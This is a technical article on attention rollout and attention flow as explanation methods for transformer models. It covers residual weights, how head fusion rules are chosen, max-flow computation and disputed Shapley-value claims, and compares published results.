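The fixed half was no better than leaving out the residual connection, and on sentiment it was worse. The measured weights helped on all three tasks, although a correlation of 0.19 is still low. Modarressi and colleagues also replaced the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that attention passes on. This raised the sentiment correlation to 0.48 with the fixed half, and to 0.73 when they added the actual residual vector instead. For this task, then, ignoring the value vectors lowered the correlation more than choosing the wrong residual weight did. The correlations measure agreement with gradients, which are themselves an explanation method, so a higher correlation doesn't prove faithfulness.

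One result from Modarressi and colleagues is a reason not to simply copy Kobayashi and colleagues' measurement into rollout. When they added only the first normalization, as that measurement does, the sentiment correlation fell from 0.73 to −0.21. Adding the second raised it to 0.77. In BERT, the two normalizations have a few extreme trained weights that pull in opposite directions, and Modarressi and colleagues suspect that counting only one normalization distorts the result. The average mixing ratio can hardly be the cause, since the first normalization only moves it from 22.3% to 18.8% in Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements. More likely, the extreme weights change which tokens appear to contribute.

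*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* found a similar problem with sentences where a single word determines the correct grammatical form of another. BERT seemed unable to use that word according to the measure that stops after the first normalization. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vectors to zero and measures how much the output of the whole layer, including the MLP, changes. According to this method, BERT did use the word, as expected of a model that gets 96% of these cases right.

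Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduce ALTI, a method that uses no separate residual weight. ALTI splits the attention block's output at each position into one vector per input position and includes the residual connection in the position's own vector. The closer a vector is to the complete output, the larger its share. The shares form a matrix whose rows each sum to 1, and ALTI multiplies these matrices across layers as rollout does.

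They then deleted the highest-ranked words and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on film reviews, the average fall was 0.074 with rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.317 with ALTI. The order was the same in all six combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison. This is evidence for measuring contributions as a whole, but it cannot show how much of the gain comes from the residual weight, because ALTI also accounts for the value vectors and their directions.

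In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate residual weight for each layer from the forward pass of newer language models that predict the next word. They compared the average rollout profile over positions in the text with the measured influence of tokens at those positions. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance between the profiles was 0.62 for attention without a residual connection and 0.09 with the estimated weights. The distance was also about 85% lower with the estimated weights than with a fixed weight of one half. These results are averages over many texts, so they do not establish that the map for any one text is accurate.

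Herasimchyk and colleagues also proved, under a mild assumption about how attention varies with position, that raising the residual weight in such a model always shifts the last position's rollout scores towards recent tokens. The wrong $\alpha$ would therefore bias every map in the same direction, so averaging over more texts would not remove the error.

### Choosing a weight for an image classifier

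All of these measurements come from language models. No comparable residual share for a vision transformer seems to have been published, and BERT's 0.8 may not apply to one. BERT normalizes the sum of old and new content after every step. ViT-Base normalizes only what goes into the attention step and the MLP, so the vectors on the residual path can grow from layer to layer, and the same attention output then makes up a smaller share of the sum. Rola also points out that DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, multiplies each channel of each branch by a trained number before adding it, so its effective residual weight isn't exactly one half either.

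Normalizing only the input does make the weight easier to measure. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that each step in such a model simply adds its output to the residual path, and compares the two lengths in Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model. The same can be done for ViT-Base by saving, at position $i$ of each layer, the vector $z_i$ before the attention step and the vector $a_i$ that the step adds (after any trained multiplier). A simple estimate is then

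$$\alpha_i = \frac{\lVert z_i \rVert}{\lVert z_i \rVert + \lVert a_i \rVert}.$$

The diagonal of the attention matrix stays in place here because $a_i$ includes the contribution from the position's attention to itself. Each row can have its own weight and still sum to 1. A simpler option is to use one average weight per layer, with a separate average for the CLS token, which is still better than using a single weight for the whole model.

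A few coordinates with very large values can dominate a vector's length, so Ferrando and colleagues use sums of absolute values instead of squares. It is worth checking whether this changes $\alpha_i$ much. The estimate also does not account for direction. A contribution that points against the old content partly erases it, but the formula gives it the same weight as one of equal length that reinforces it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* therefore also measures the angle between each contribution and the residual path, and finds an abrupt change halfway through Llama.

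Anyone who cannot measure the ratio should compute the map at several weights, for example 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and publish all of them, because publishing only the most convincing map would select for plausibility. Computing the extra maps takes almost no extra computation once the attention matrices are in memory. The maps need a common colour scale so that readers can see any loss of contrast. Patches that rank near the top at every weight are a safer basis for a conclusion than patches that do so only at 0.5.

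## Combining the heads of a layer

Rollout needs one attention matrix per layer, but each layer of ViT-Base has 12 heads, each with its own matrix. Abnar and Zuidema average them "for simplicity". Others take the maximum or the minimum, or follow each head separately through the whole network. The choice can change which patch receives the highest score.

### Why heads mix between layers

The output projection turns each head's output into a vector of 768 numbers and adds the 12 vectors together at every position. The sum does not show which part came from which head. Every head in the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the combined state, so it can use the output of any earlier head, and head 3 in layer 6 is no more closely connected to head 3 in layer 5 than to the other heads in that layer.

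The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If a programmer swaps heads 3 and 7 in layer 6 with all their trained matrices, including their parts of the output projection, the sum of the heads' contributions stays the same, so the model gives the same output for every image. But a method that pairs heads by number across layers can give different maps before and after the swap.

Averaging avoids this problem. Write $\hat{A}_h^{(\ell)} = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)A_h^{(\ell)}$ for the matrix of a single head mixed with the identity. The matrix that rollout uses for layer $\ell$ is the average of these over the $H$ heads, and multiplying out the product over $L$ layers gives

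$$R = \frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \hat{A}^{(L)}_{h_L}\cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}_{h_2}\hat{A}^{(1)}_{h_1}.$$

Averaging the heads in each layer before multiplying across layers gives the same result as computing a separate rollout for every possible sequence of heads, one head per layer, and averaging those rollouts with equal weight. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has $12^{12}$ such sequences, or about 8.9 trillion. Computing one rollout per head number, using head 1 in every layer, then head 2 in every layer, and so on, covers only 12 of them.

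Weighting the heads equally is a much weaker part of the method, since it treats every head as equally important. With a weighted mean, each sequence of heads across the layers counts in proportion to the product of their weights. *GMAR* (2025) derives such weights from gradients.

### What averaging does to a sharp head

Suppose 11 heads in a layer of ViT-Base spread the CLS token's attention evenly over all 197 positions, while the twelfth puts 0.9 on one patch. Averaging the heads gives that patch a weight of 0.08 and every other patch 0.0047. The patch's weight is now less than a tenth of what the twelfth head gave it, but it is still 17 times that of any other patch, so a single sharp head in a single layer remains easy to see.

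The dilution is much worse when content must pass through sharp heads in several layers. If three successive steps each depend on one such head, only one in 1,728 sequences of heads through those layers uses all three. With a residual weight of one half, the path's weight is about 0.09 if we follow the right heads and 0.00006 after averaging. An average token scores 0.005, so this path would not be visible on the map.

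Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, studied a version of RoBERTa trained to judge the sentiment of tweets. The model rated "John is a good killer." as negative with a probability of 89%, but adding a smiling emoji changed the label to positive, at 59%. Even so, attention flow on the averaged heads ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji little weight. Computing the flow for each head separately revealed heads whose flow to the emoji was 1.0.

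Researchers knew before rollout that heads differ in importance. In 2019, Voita and colleagues concluded from translation models that a few specialized heads contribute the most. According to *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), they used relevance propagation to compare the heads within each layer but did not carry the scores back to the input to make a heatmap. *CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) proposes a way to attribute a vision transformer's behaviour to single heads.

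A head with sharply focused attention isn't necessarily important, because attention weights don't reflect the size of the value vectors. So a fusion rule that uses only attention weights can't reliably identify the important heads.

### Mean, maximum, minimum and discarding

The table shows the CLS row of a small layer with three heads and three patches, and the results of applying the common fusion rules to it. The last column gives the effective residual weight if the program adds the identity matrix to the fused matrix and then divides each row by its sum.

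| | CLS | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum | Residual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | .05 | .70 | .20 | .05 | 1.00 | .50 |
| Head 2 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | 1.00 | .50 |
| Head 3 | .15 | .10 | .45 | .30 | 1.00 | .50 |
| Mean | .15 | .35 | .30 | .20 | 1.00 | .50 |
| Maximum | .25 | .70 | .45 | .30 | 1.70 | .37 |
| Minimum | .05 | .10 | .20 | .05 | .40 | .71 |
| Maximum, weakest half set to zero | 0 | .70 | .45 | 0 | 1.15 | .47 |

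With the mean, $a$ is slightly ahead of $b$. The maximum widens that lead, because a patch needs strong attention from only one head to score highly. The minimum puts $b$ ahead by two to one, because a patch scores highly only if every head attends to it, and head 3 gives $a$ very little. One head that attends to nothing useful can therefore suppress a patch that all the others attend to.

The fusion rule also changes the residual weight. If the fused row sums to $s$, the residual weight becomes $1/(1+s)$. Taking the maximum makes $s$ larger than 1 whenever the heads disagree. In ViT-Base, $s$ could in principle reach 12, which would reduce the residual weight to 1/13. Taking the minimum makes $s$ smaller and raises the residual weight. Since the measurements in BERT suggest a residual weight of around 0.8, a map made with the minimum might look better because of its higher residual weight,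 regardless of how it combines the heads. Scaling each fused row to sum to 1 before adding the identity matrix would prevent the fusion rule from changing the residual weight.

Many of the settings now in use come from *vit-explain*, a program that Jacob Gildenblat published in December 2020. Its documentation recommends either the minimum, or the maximum combined with discarding the weakest weights, because these seem to work better in practice than the mean. The only evidence is five example images. One compares the minimum with the mean. The other four compare the mean without discarding to the maximum with discarding, so they change two settings at once, and they discard 99% of the weights in one image and 90% in the other three. These images can show that a map looks cleaner, but not that it is more faithful.

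Other software combines these options in different ways. OpenXAI Project's *attn rollout* takes the minimum and discards 90% of the weights by default, although it cites only Abnar and Zuidema's paper, which does neither. Orobix's *vit explainability* also discards 90% but takes the mean, and PyHealth takes the mean and discards nothing. Two people can therefore run "attention rollout" on the same model and image and get different maps. Anyone publishing a map should report the fusion rule and the share of weights discarded.

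A demonstration app on Hugging Face, based on Gildenblat's code, discards the weakest 90% of weights across the whole fused matrix rather than within each row. For ViT-Base, this leaves 3,881 of 38,809 weights, or about 20 per row on average. But a row with evenly spread attention can lose all its weights while rows with sharp peaks keep theirs. If the CLS row loses all its weights on patches, the map is computed as if the CLS token received no information from the image in that layer. According to a comment in the code, the CLS token is exempt from discarding, but the code protects only the token's weight on itself.

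The same app also normalizes the matrix incorrectly, dividing column $j$ by the sum of row $j$ instead of dividing each row by its own sum. With the plain mean this makes no difference, because all the row sums are equal. After some attention is discarded, the sums differ, and a patch's score depends partly on how much of its own outgoing attention was kept. With mean fusion, the error can change the relative weight of two columns by up to a factor of two in a single layer. In PyTorch, adding `keepdim=True` to the sum fixes it.

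### Following one head at a time

An average cannot tell us what a particular head does, so some researchers prefer to analyse heads separately. Abnar and Zuidema describe a way to do this that still allows for mixing. To analyse head $k$ in layer $\ell$, they multiply that head's matrix by the rollout of all the layers below, with the heads of those layers merged:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell,k)} = A_k^{(\ell)}\,\bar{R}^{(\ell-1)}.$$

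The result shows which input tokens the head draws on, whichever heads brought their content there. Renumbering the heads only changes the labels on the maps. (Abnar and Zuidema write that they sum the lower heads. The sum needs dividing by $H$ before the identity matrix comes in, or attention would outweigh the residual connection by 12 to 1 in ViT-Base.)

The alternative is to pair heads by number, multiplying the matrices of head 1 from every layer, then doing the same for head 2, and so on. This can miss content that passes through heads with different numbers. For example, a model might have two layers of two heads and a residual weight of one half. In the first layer, head 1 copies content from patch $a$ to position $b$. In the second, the CLS token attends to position $b$ in head 2. Otherwise, each position attends only to itself. Content from $a$ reaches the CLS token through head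 1 and then head 2, so neither head's product includes it.

| Method | CLS | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 in both layers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2 in both layers | .50 | 0 | .50 |
| Head 1, then head 2 | .50 | .25 | .25 |
| Standard rollout | .75 | .0625 | .1875 |

Pairing heads by number gives patch $a$ a score of zero in both maps. If we swap the labels of the two heads in the second layer, $a$ gets a score of .25 in one of the maps, although the model has not changed. Standard rollout gives $a$ the same small score with either labeling.

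Metzger and colleagues accept the objection in principle, because the output projection gives each head access to the results of all earlier heads, so a head may do something unrelated to what the head with the same number did in earlier layers. Yet they report that heads tend to keep their tasks in practice, and that separate maps were easy to interpret. One model made the pilot male when it translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German. One head's map highlighted "pilot lost her", and another's highlighted "pilot" and "suitcase". They conclude that the first head is where to look for the source of the gender bias. In a model trained on logical formulas, two heads focused on the parts of a formula that concerned different time steps.

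These examples are suggestive, but Metzger and colleagues did not measure how often heads with the same number keep the same task from layer to layer, or switch off the suspected head to see whether the translation changed. There is also reason to doubt that such heads share a task. In standard training, the heads of a layer start from random weights drawn in the same way, and nothing in the calculation depends on their order. Over many training runs, head 3 in layer 6 should therefore be no more likely to continue the work of head 3 in layer 5 than that of any other head in layer 5. The heads in a particular model may still line up by chance. Alternatively, a map built from one head per layer may look sharper than an average regardless of which heads are used.

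### Rollout FEM

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, built a method on keeping heads apart. Rollout FEM (for "Feature Explanation Method", an earlier technique for convolutional networks) works in four steps:

1. For each head number $h$, add the identity matrix to that head's attention matrix in every layer and multiply the results across layers. Call the product $P_h$.
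2. Compute the mean $\mu_h$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of all the values in $P_h$.
3. Replace each value by 1 if it is at least $\mu_h + K\sigma_h$, and by 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply each of these binary matrices by the largest value in its $P_h$, add them up over the heads, and read off the CLS row.

(The published formula for the product leaves out the identity matrix, but the text and the formula for a gradient-weighted version both include it.)

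Ayyar and colleagues argue that the threshold adapts to each head and suppresses flat ones, which would otherwise dilute the strong signals. The threshold adapts only through the standard deviation, because every row of $P_h$ sums to the same number ($2^{12}$ in ViT-Base), which makes the mean identical for all heads. It also does not remove flat heads. A flat head has a small standard deviation, so values only slightly above the mean can pass. If its values are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of them exceed the threshold at $K = 1$, however flat the head is. The weight in step 4 does limit a flat head's influence, because the head's largest value is small. But that value comes from the whole matrix and may lie outside the CLS row, in a part that the heatmap never shows.

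Ayyar and colleagues ran their experiments on ViT-B/16. For comparison with human gaze, they used 284 photographs from MexCulture, a collection of Mexican buildings sorted into four classes, and 1,000 images from SALICON. They also ran perturbation tests and averaged the class score over all steps. The average should be low for deletion, which masks the highest-ranked pixels first, and high for insertion, which adds those pixels first to an empty image.

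| Measure | MexCulture: rollout | MexCulture: Rollout FEM | SALICON: rollout | SALICON: Rollout FEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with gaze map | .647 | .661 | .647 | .704 |
| Correlation with gaze map | .410 | .450 | .550 | .603 |
| Insertion | .848 | .867 | .517 | .518 |
| Deletion | .345 | .323 | .324 | .323 |

On MexCulture, Rollout FEM improved on rollout in both plausibility and faithfulness. On SALICON, its maps came closer than rollout's to where people look, but the perturbation scores were almost the same. The deletion scores differed by .001, which is negligible when the score varies by about .06 between images. So the gain in plausibility is more consistent than the gain in faithfulness.

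Rollout FEM's maps also changed less under small changes to the input on both datasets. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ayyar and colleagues measured the gap between the results of masking the lowest-ranked pixels first and masking the highest-ranked first, where a larger gap is better. Rollout FEM scored 8.05, which was better than rollout but worse than the 8.69 of AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method. Rollout FEM adds little computation, taking 0.012 seconds per image against 0.011 for rollout.

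Ayyar and colleagues tried values of $K$ from −0.5 to 2 on MexCulture and got the best results between 0.5 and 1. They don't state which value they used for the main comparison. If they chose it from this experiment, the MexCulture figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they tuned and tested on the same dataset.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Rollout FEM differs from standard rollout in two ways, keeping heads apart and applying a threshold, so the improvement could come entirely from the threshold. Applying the same threshold to a standard rollout map would test this. Another useful test would be to shuffle the head numbers within each layer before step 1. If the shuffled version scored just as well, the benefit could not come from following the same head from layer to layer.

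## Computing attention flow as a maximum-flow problem

Attention flow uses the same matrices $\hat{A}^{(\ell)}$ as rollout but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that the pipes could carry between the final CLS state and that token. Computing this score is a maximum-flow problem.

### The network and its rules

A model with $L$ layers and $n$ tokens gives a graph with $L+1$ rows of $n$ nodes. Node $(\ell, i)$ stands for position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and row 0 holds the input tokens. Each node $(\ell, i)$ with $\ell \geq 1$ has an edge to every node $(\ell-1, j)$, with capacity $\hat{A}^{(\ell)}_{ij}$. The graph for ViT-Base has 2,561 nodes and 465,708 edges.

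A flow assigns an amount $f_e$ to each edge $e$. This amount must lie between zero and the edge's capacity, and the flow into every node except the source and sink must equal the flow out. The value of the flow is the total that leaves the source. Abnar and Zuidema compute the maximum flow value separately for each input token, with the final CLS state as the source and that token as the sink. Reversing all the edges and swapping the source and sink gives the same scores.

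In the three-token example used to explain rollout, the final CLS state can send .6 to the CLS position, .1 to position $a$ and .3 to position $b$. Each of these positions can then send an input token at most the matching entry of the first layer's matrix. With two layers, each path to that token runs through a different intermediate position, so it carries the smaller of its two capacities.

| Position after layer 1 | Capacity from final CLS | Capacity to $a$ | Flow to $a$ | Capacity to $b$ | Flow to $b$ |
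|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | .6 | .3 | .3 | .1 | .1 |
| $a$ | .1 | .7 | .1 | .3 | .1 |
| $b$ | .3 | 0 | 0 | .9 | .3 |
| Total | | | .4 | | .5 |

The same calculation gives the CLS token a score of .6 + 0 + .1 = .7. The three scores sum to 1.6, although the edges leaving the final CLS state have a total capacity of only 1, because each score is computed separately with the full capacity of every edge available. For example, the .1 that can pass through position $a$ counts towards the scores of both $a$ and $b$. Flow scores are therefore not shares of a fixed total, and adding up the scores of neighbouring patches can overstate what the whole region could receive. Metzger and colleagues also warn against comparing flow values between architectures, since the absolute numbers have no meaning.

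In deeper models, paths share edges, and adding up each path's smallest capacity would exceed what the shared edges can carry. A simple solver finds any path from source to sink with spare capacity on every edge, sends as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats until no such path remains. Later paths may cancel flow sent along earlier ones, so a poor early choice doesn't reduce the final total.

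We can check the answer with the max-flow min-cut theorem, by which the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink. In the example, removing the edges from the final CLS state to positions $a$ and $b$ (.1 and .3) and the edge from the CLS position to token $b$ (.1) cuts off $b$. These capacities add up to .5, so no routing can give $b$ a higher score.

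### Bottlenecks instead of products

Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, while attention flow takes the smallest. A path through 12 layers with a weight of .5 at every step gets about .0002 from rollout, but it can carry a flow of .5. A long path can therefore carry as much flow as a short one with the same smallest weight. This tends to even out the scores. In the example, $b$ leads $a$ by 44% under rollout and by 25% under attention flow.

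A token's flow score is never lower than its rollout score. We can let each edge carry an amount equal to the probability that rollout's random walk uses that edge and ends at token $j$. These amounts form a valid flow because none exceeds its edge's weight, and the amount entering each intermediate position equals the amount leaving it. The value of this flow is the rollout score of $j$, so the maximum flow is at least that large.

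A token's flow score also cannot exceed 1, the total capacity leaving the final CLS state, or the sum of the token's column in $\hat{A}^{(1)}$, the total capacity of the edges leading to it. In the example, the CLS token reaches the second limit, since its column sum and its score are both .7.

These limits can make attention flow insensitive to what the model does. Suppose that attention is even in the first two and the last two layers of ViT-Base. Every patch then gets a flow score of 1, whatever the eight layers in between attend to. The last two layers can spread the flow over all 197 positions, about .005 at each. The residual connection gives every position an edge to itself with a capacity of at least .5, which is enough to carry that amount down through the middle layers, and the first two layers can then collect it at any chosen patch. Rollout scores, by contrast, would depend on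 the middle layers.

Real attention is less even, but something similar happens in at least one trained model. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) computed attention flow for several language models of 28 or 36 layers. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, the flow always equalled an upper limit set by the last layer alone. Each position in these models reads only from itself and earlier positions, so this limit is higher for earlier tokens. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest.

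The same experiments suggest that attention flow did poorly in these models because it adds up very many weak paths, not because it uses the bottleneck rule. Jin and colleagues also scored each token by its single widest path, which uses the bottleneck rule but adds nothing from other paths. They compared both sets of scores with how much the answer changed when they replaced each token. The average rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.63 for the widest path, depending on the dataset, and never above about 0.2 for attention flow.

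### What the computation costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of attention flow as $O(d^2 n^4)$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, which is the square of the number of edges in the graph. A single row of rollout takes $O(d\,n^2)$. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of patches, which multiplies the work for rollout by about 16 and the bound for attention flow by about 256. The bound is for the worst case, and solvers are often faster, but a heatmap from ViT-Base still needs 196 separate runs, one for each patch.

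Jin and colleagues timed attention flow and rollout on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with prompts of at most about 300 tokens. Attention flow took around 73 seconds per prompt, and rollout took 0.1 milliseconds. They also timed measuring each token's influence directly, by replacing one token at a time and rerunning the model. On a graphics processor, this took 4.4 seconds per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. A faster solver would narrow the gap, but at these speeds there seems to be little reason to approximate a token's influence with attention flow, since measuring it directly takes less time.

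Attention flow is practical to compute for short inputs. Metzger and colleagues computed flows for a sentence of about a dozen words in the 12-layer language model GPT-2 in 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer. For larger inputs, they suggest shrinking the graph by skipping layers, averaging layers, or merging the pieces of a word into one node.

*FlowPrune* (2025) shrinks the graph more systematically. It uses the max-flow min-cut theorem to find edges and layers that hardly limit the flow, and removes them before running the solver. In tests on LLaMA and on LLaVA, which also takes images, the pruned graph gave nearly the same scores as the full one and picked out the same influential tokens. Pruning makes attention flow more practical for large models, but this close match isn't evidence that attention flow itself is faithful to how the model works.

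### How well the scores matched measured importance

The original evidence for attention flow comes mostly from the six-layer model trained on the verb task. Abnar and Zuidema ranked the tokens of 2,000 test sentences by input gradients and by the effect of blank-out, which replaces one token at a time with a marker for unknown words. The table shows the average rank correlation of each attention score with these rankings when the score starts from the CLS state after layer 1, 3 or 6.

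| | Blank-out: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Gradients: layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and attention flow did almost equally well on blank-out. Attention flow did better in the middle layers and on gradients. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that attention flow's scores are more reliable than rollout's. They argued that because both methods rest on rough assumptions, rollout's strict proportions don't make it more accurate, and attention flow's looser treatment seems to help.

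The last-layer correlation with blank-out varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for attention flow and 0.24 for rollout. Many sentences therefore had much worse maps than average.

Raw attention in the first layer is also underrated. On this task, it reached 0.69 and 0.53, almost the same as rollout over all six layers (0.71 and 0.54).

The first-layer figures are also odd. With only one layer there is nothing to combine, so rollout and attention flow are identical and differ from raw attention only in the added identity matrix. In the CLS row, this halves every weight and then adds 0.5 to the CLS token's weight on itself. The ranking of the words by weight can't change, yet the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for the other two.

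The fall must come from the CLS token moving to the top of the ranking, so the comparison ranked CLS along with the words. Some of the improvement in later layers may then reflect the CLS token's score dropping again as content mixes, rather than a better ordering of the words. Repeating the comparison without the CLS score, which a heatmap leaves out anyway, would show how much of the improvement remains.

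Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from film reviews. In the last layer, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. The standard deviation between sentences was about 0.2, so 100 sentences are too few to establish such small differences.

Their remaining evidence is a few examples. For "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", they checked whether each method linked the blank more strongly to the name matching BERT's more probable pronoun, "his" or "her". Only attention flow did. In a similar sentence about an author and Sara, rollout did too. With two sentences and two possible answers, these matches could easily be luck.

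### The claim that flows are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer attention flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Every group of players $S$ has a payoff $v(S)$. Let the players join one at a time, and record how much the payoff rises when player $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over all $n!$ possible orders:

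$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\,\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the group that joined before $i$. It is the only way of dividing the payoff that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the full payoff, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares from two separate games can be added. Guarantees of this kind would be welcome for heatmaps, which have hardly any.

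In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's version, the players are tokens in the same layer, and a group's payoff is the flow when only that group's nodes are open. They run the solver once on the whole graph and score each token by the flow leaving its node. The argument is that tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one removes its own flow and leaves the others unaffected. Each token would then add the same amount no matter when it joined, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

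Metzger and colleagues found the mistake, showing that tokens without a direct connection can still compete for the same capacity further along. In their example, a third position reads two tokens with a weight of .5 each, but the only edge to that position from the layer above also has a capacity of .5. The maximum flow is therefore .5 whether one token is available or both, so each token has a Shapley value of .25. But a solver may send the whole flow through one token and none through the other, which breaks the condition that equal contributors get equal shares.

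The three-token example has the same problem. If we leave out the CLS token, the payoffs are .4 for $a$, .5 for $b$ and .8 rather than .9 for the two together, because both use the same .1 that passes through position $a$.

| Order of joining | Added by $a$ | Added by $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | .4 | .4 |
| $b$, then $a$ | .3 | .5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | .35 | .45 |

The separate flows of .4 and .5 are too high. A joint flow adds up to .8, but a solver can divide the contested .1 in any way, so it may return anything from .3 to .4 for $a$. If the CLS token is included as well, the total rises to 1 and patch $a$ can receive anything from 0 to .4.

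Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that the flow "is only calculated once", with the entire graph, and not again for each group. If this means that a group's payoff is the sum of its members' amounts in that one fixed solution, then no competition can arise and the proof holds. But it then holds for any list of numbers, because each player always adds exactly its own score, and the average over all orders is that score. Rollout's .25 and .36 are Shapley values in the same sense, even though Ethayarajh and Jurafsky maintain that rollout scores cannot be.

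Metzger and colleagues take this approach. They run a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, a correspondence they call "trivial". In the example, the payoff of $a$ and $b$ together would be .9, more than the network can deliver to them.

The dispute matters because people might draw conclusions from the guarantees. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has flow in one layer but none in the next, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the label. But softmax weights are always above zero, so no token has exactly zero flow in a model where every position can read from every other. More importantly, the payoff in this game is an amount of flow, so even correct Shapley values would only divide up the flow. A token can have a large flow without affecting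 the class score if its value vectors are small. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this, noting that the total flow does not reflect whether the prediction is correct.

### Choosing one of many joint flows

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, reject the original Shapley claim because a joint flow is not unique. They solved the same problem twice, once with the edges running from the output to the input and once in reverse. For every sentence they tried, the two solutions had the same total flow but divided it differently among the tokens. An explanation based on such a flow would therefore depend on an arbitrary detail of the program.

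This ambiguity does not affect the scores that Abnar and Zuidema defined. Each score is the value of a separate maximum flow for one token, and that value is unique even when several routings achieve it. The ambiguity comes from reading all the scores off one joint flow, which saves time by requiring only a single run.

To pick one solution, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier. In the notation used here, they look for the flow that maximizes

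$$|f| + \mu \sum_e \big[\log f_e + \log(c_e - f_e)\big],$$

where $|f|$ is the value of the flow, $c_e$ is the capacity of edge $e$ and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity when an edge is almost empty or almost full, so the best solution avoids both extremes wherever it can. The expression has exactly one maximum, and the value of the flow there approaches the true maximum as $\mu$ shrinks.

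For the joint flow to $a$ and $b$ in the example, the barrier solution splits the contested .1 nearly in half, giving about .353 to $a$ and .447 to $b$. These numbers are close to the Shapley values of .35 and .45 only by coincidence. If position $a$ read with weights (0, .9, .1) in the first layer instead of (0, .7, .3), the payoffs of $a$, of $b$ and of the pair would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values. But the barrier solution would change to about .366 and .434.

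Azarkhalili and Libbrecht nevertheless prove that their scores are Shapley values. They define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows in the one barrier solution for the whole graph. This is the additive game again, and the proof repeats the argument that blocking one token leaves the others unaffected. The barrier makes the scores well defined, an improvement on an arbitrary joint flow, but it doesn't solve the problem of competition that Metzger and colleagues raised.

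### Generalized Attention Flow in tests

The method's other change is in the capacities. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compare three versions, each averaged over heads:

- AF uses the attention weights.
- GF uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, with negative values set to zero.
- AGF multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and again sets negative values to zero.

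None of the three adds the identity matrix for the residual connection, so every step of a path has to follow an attention weight. All three also start the flow from every final position, although a BERT classifier uses only the CLS state. This does no harm when gradients are used, because a position's attention in the last layer affects only its own final state. The gradients are therefore zero for every position except CLS, and flow can start only from CLS. In AF, flow can start from the other positions too, so states that the classifier never uses contribute to the scores. AF is therefore not quite the same as the 2020 version of attention flow, and may well be worse.

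They tested the methods on BERT classifiers for five text datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, Yelp and Amazon contain customer reviews, and AG News contains news articles to sort by topic. They masked the highest-ranked 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability, where a larger fall is better.

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
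|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| AF | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| GF | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Best method without flow | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Even without gradients, flow did better than rollout on four of the five collections, and rollout did worse than raw attention on the same four. These results support flow over rollout more strongly than the 2020 correlations do, because they directly measure what happens to the prediction.

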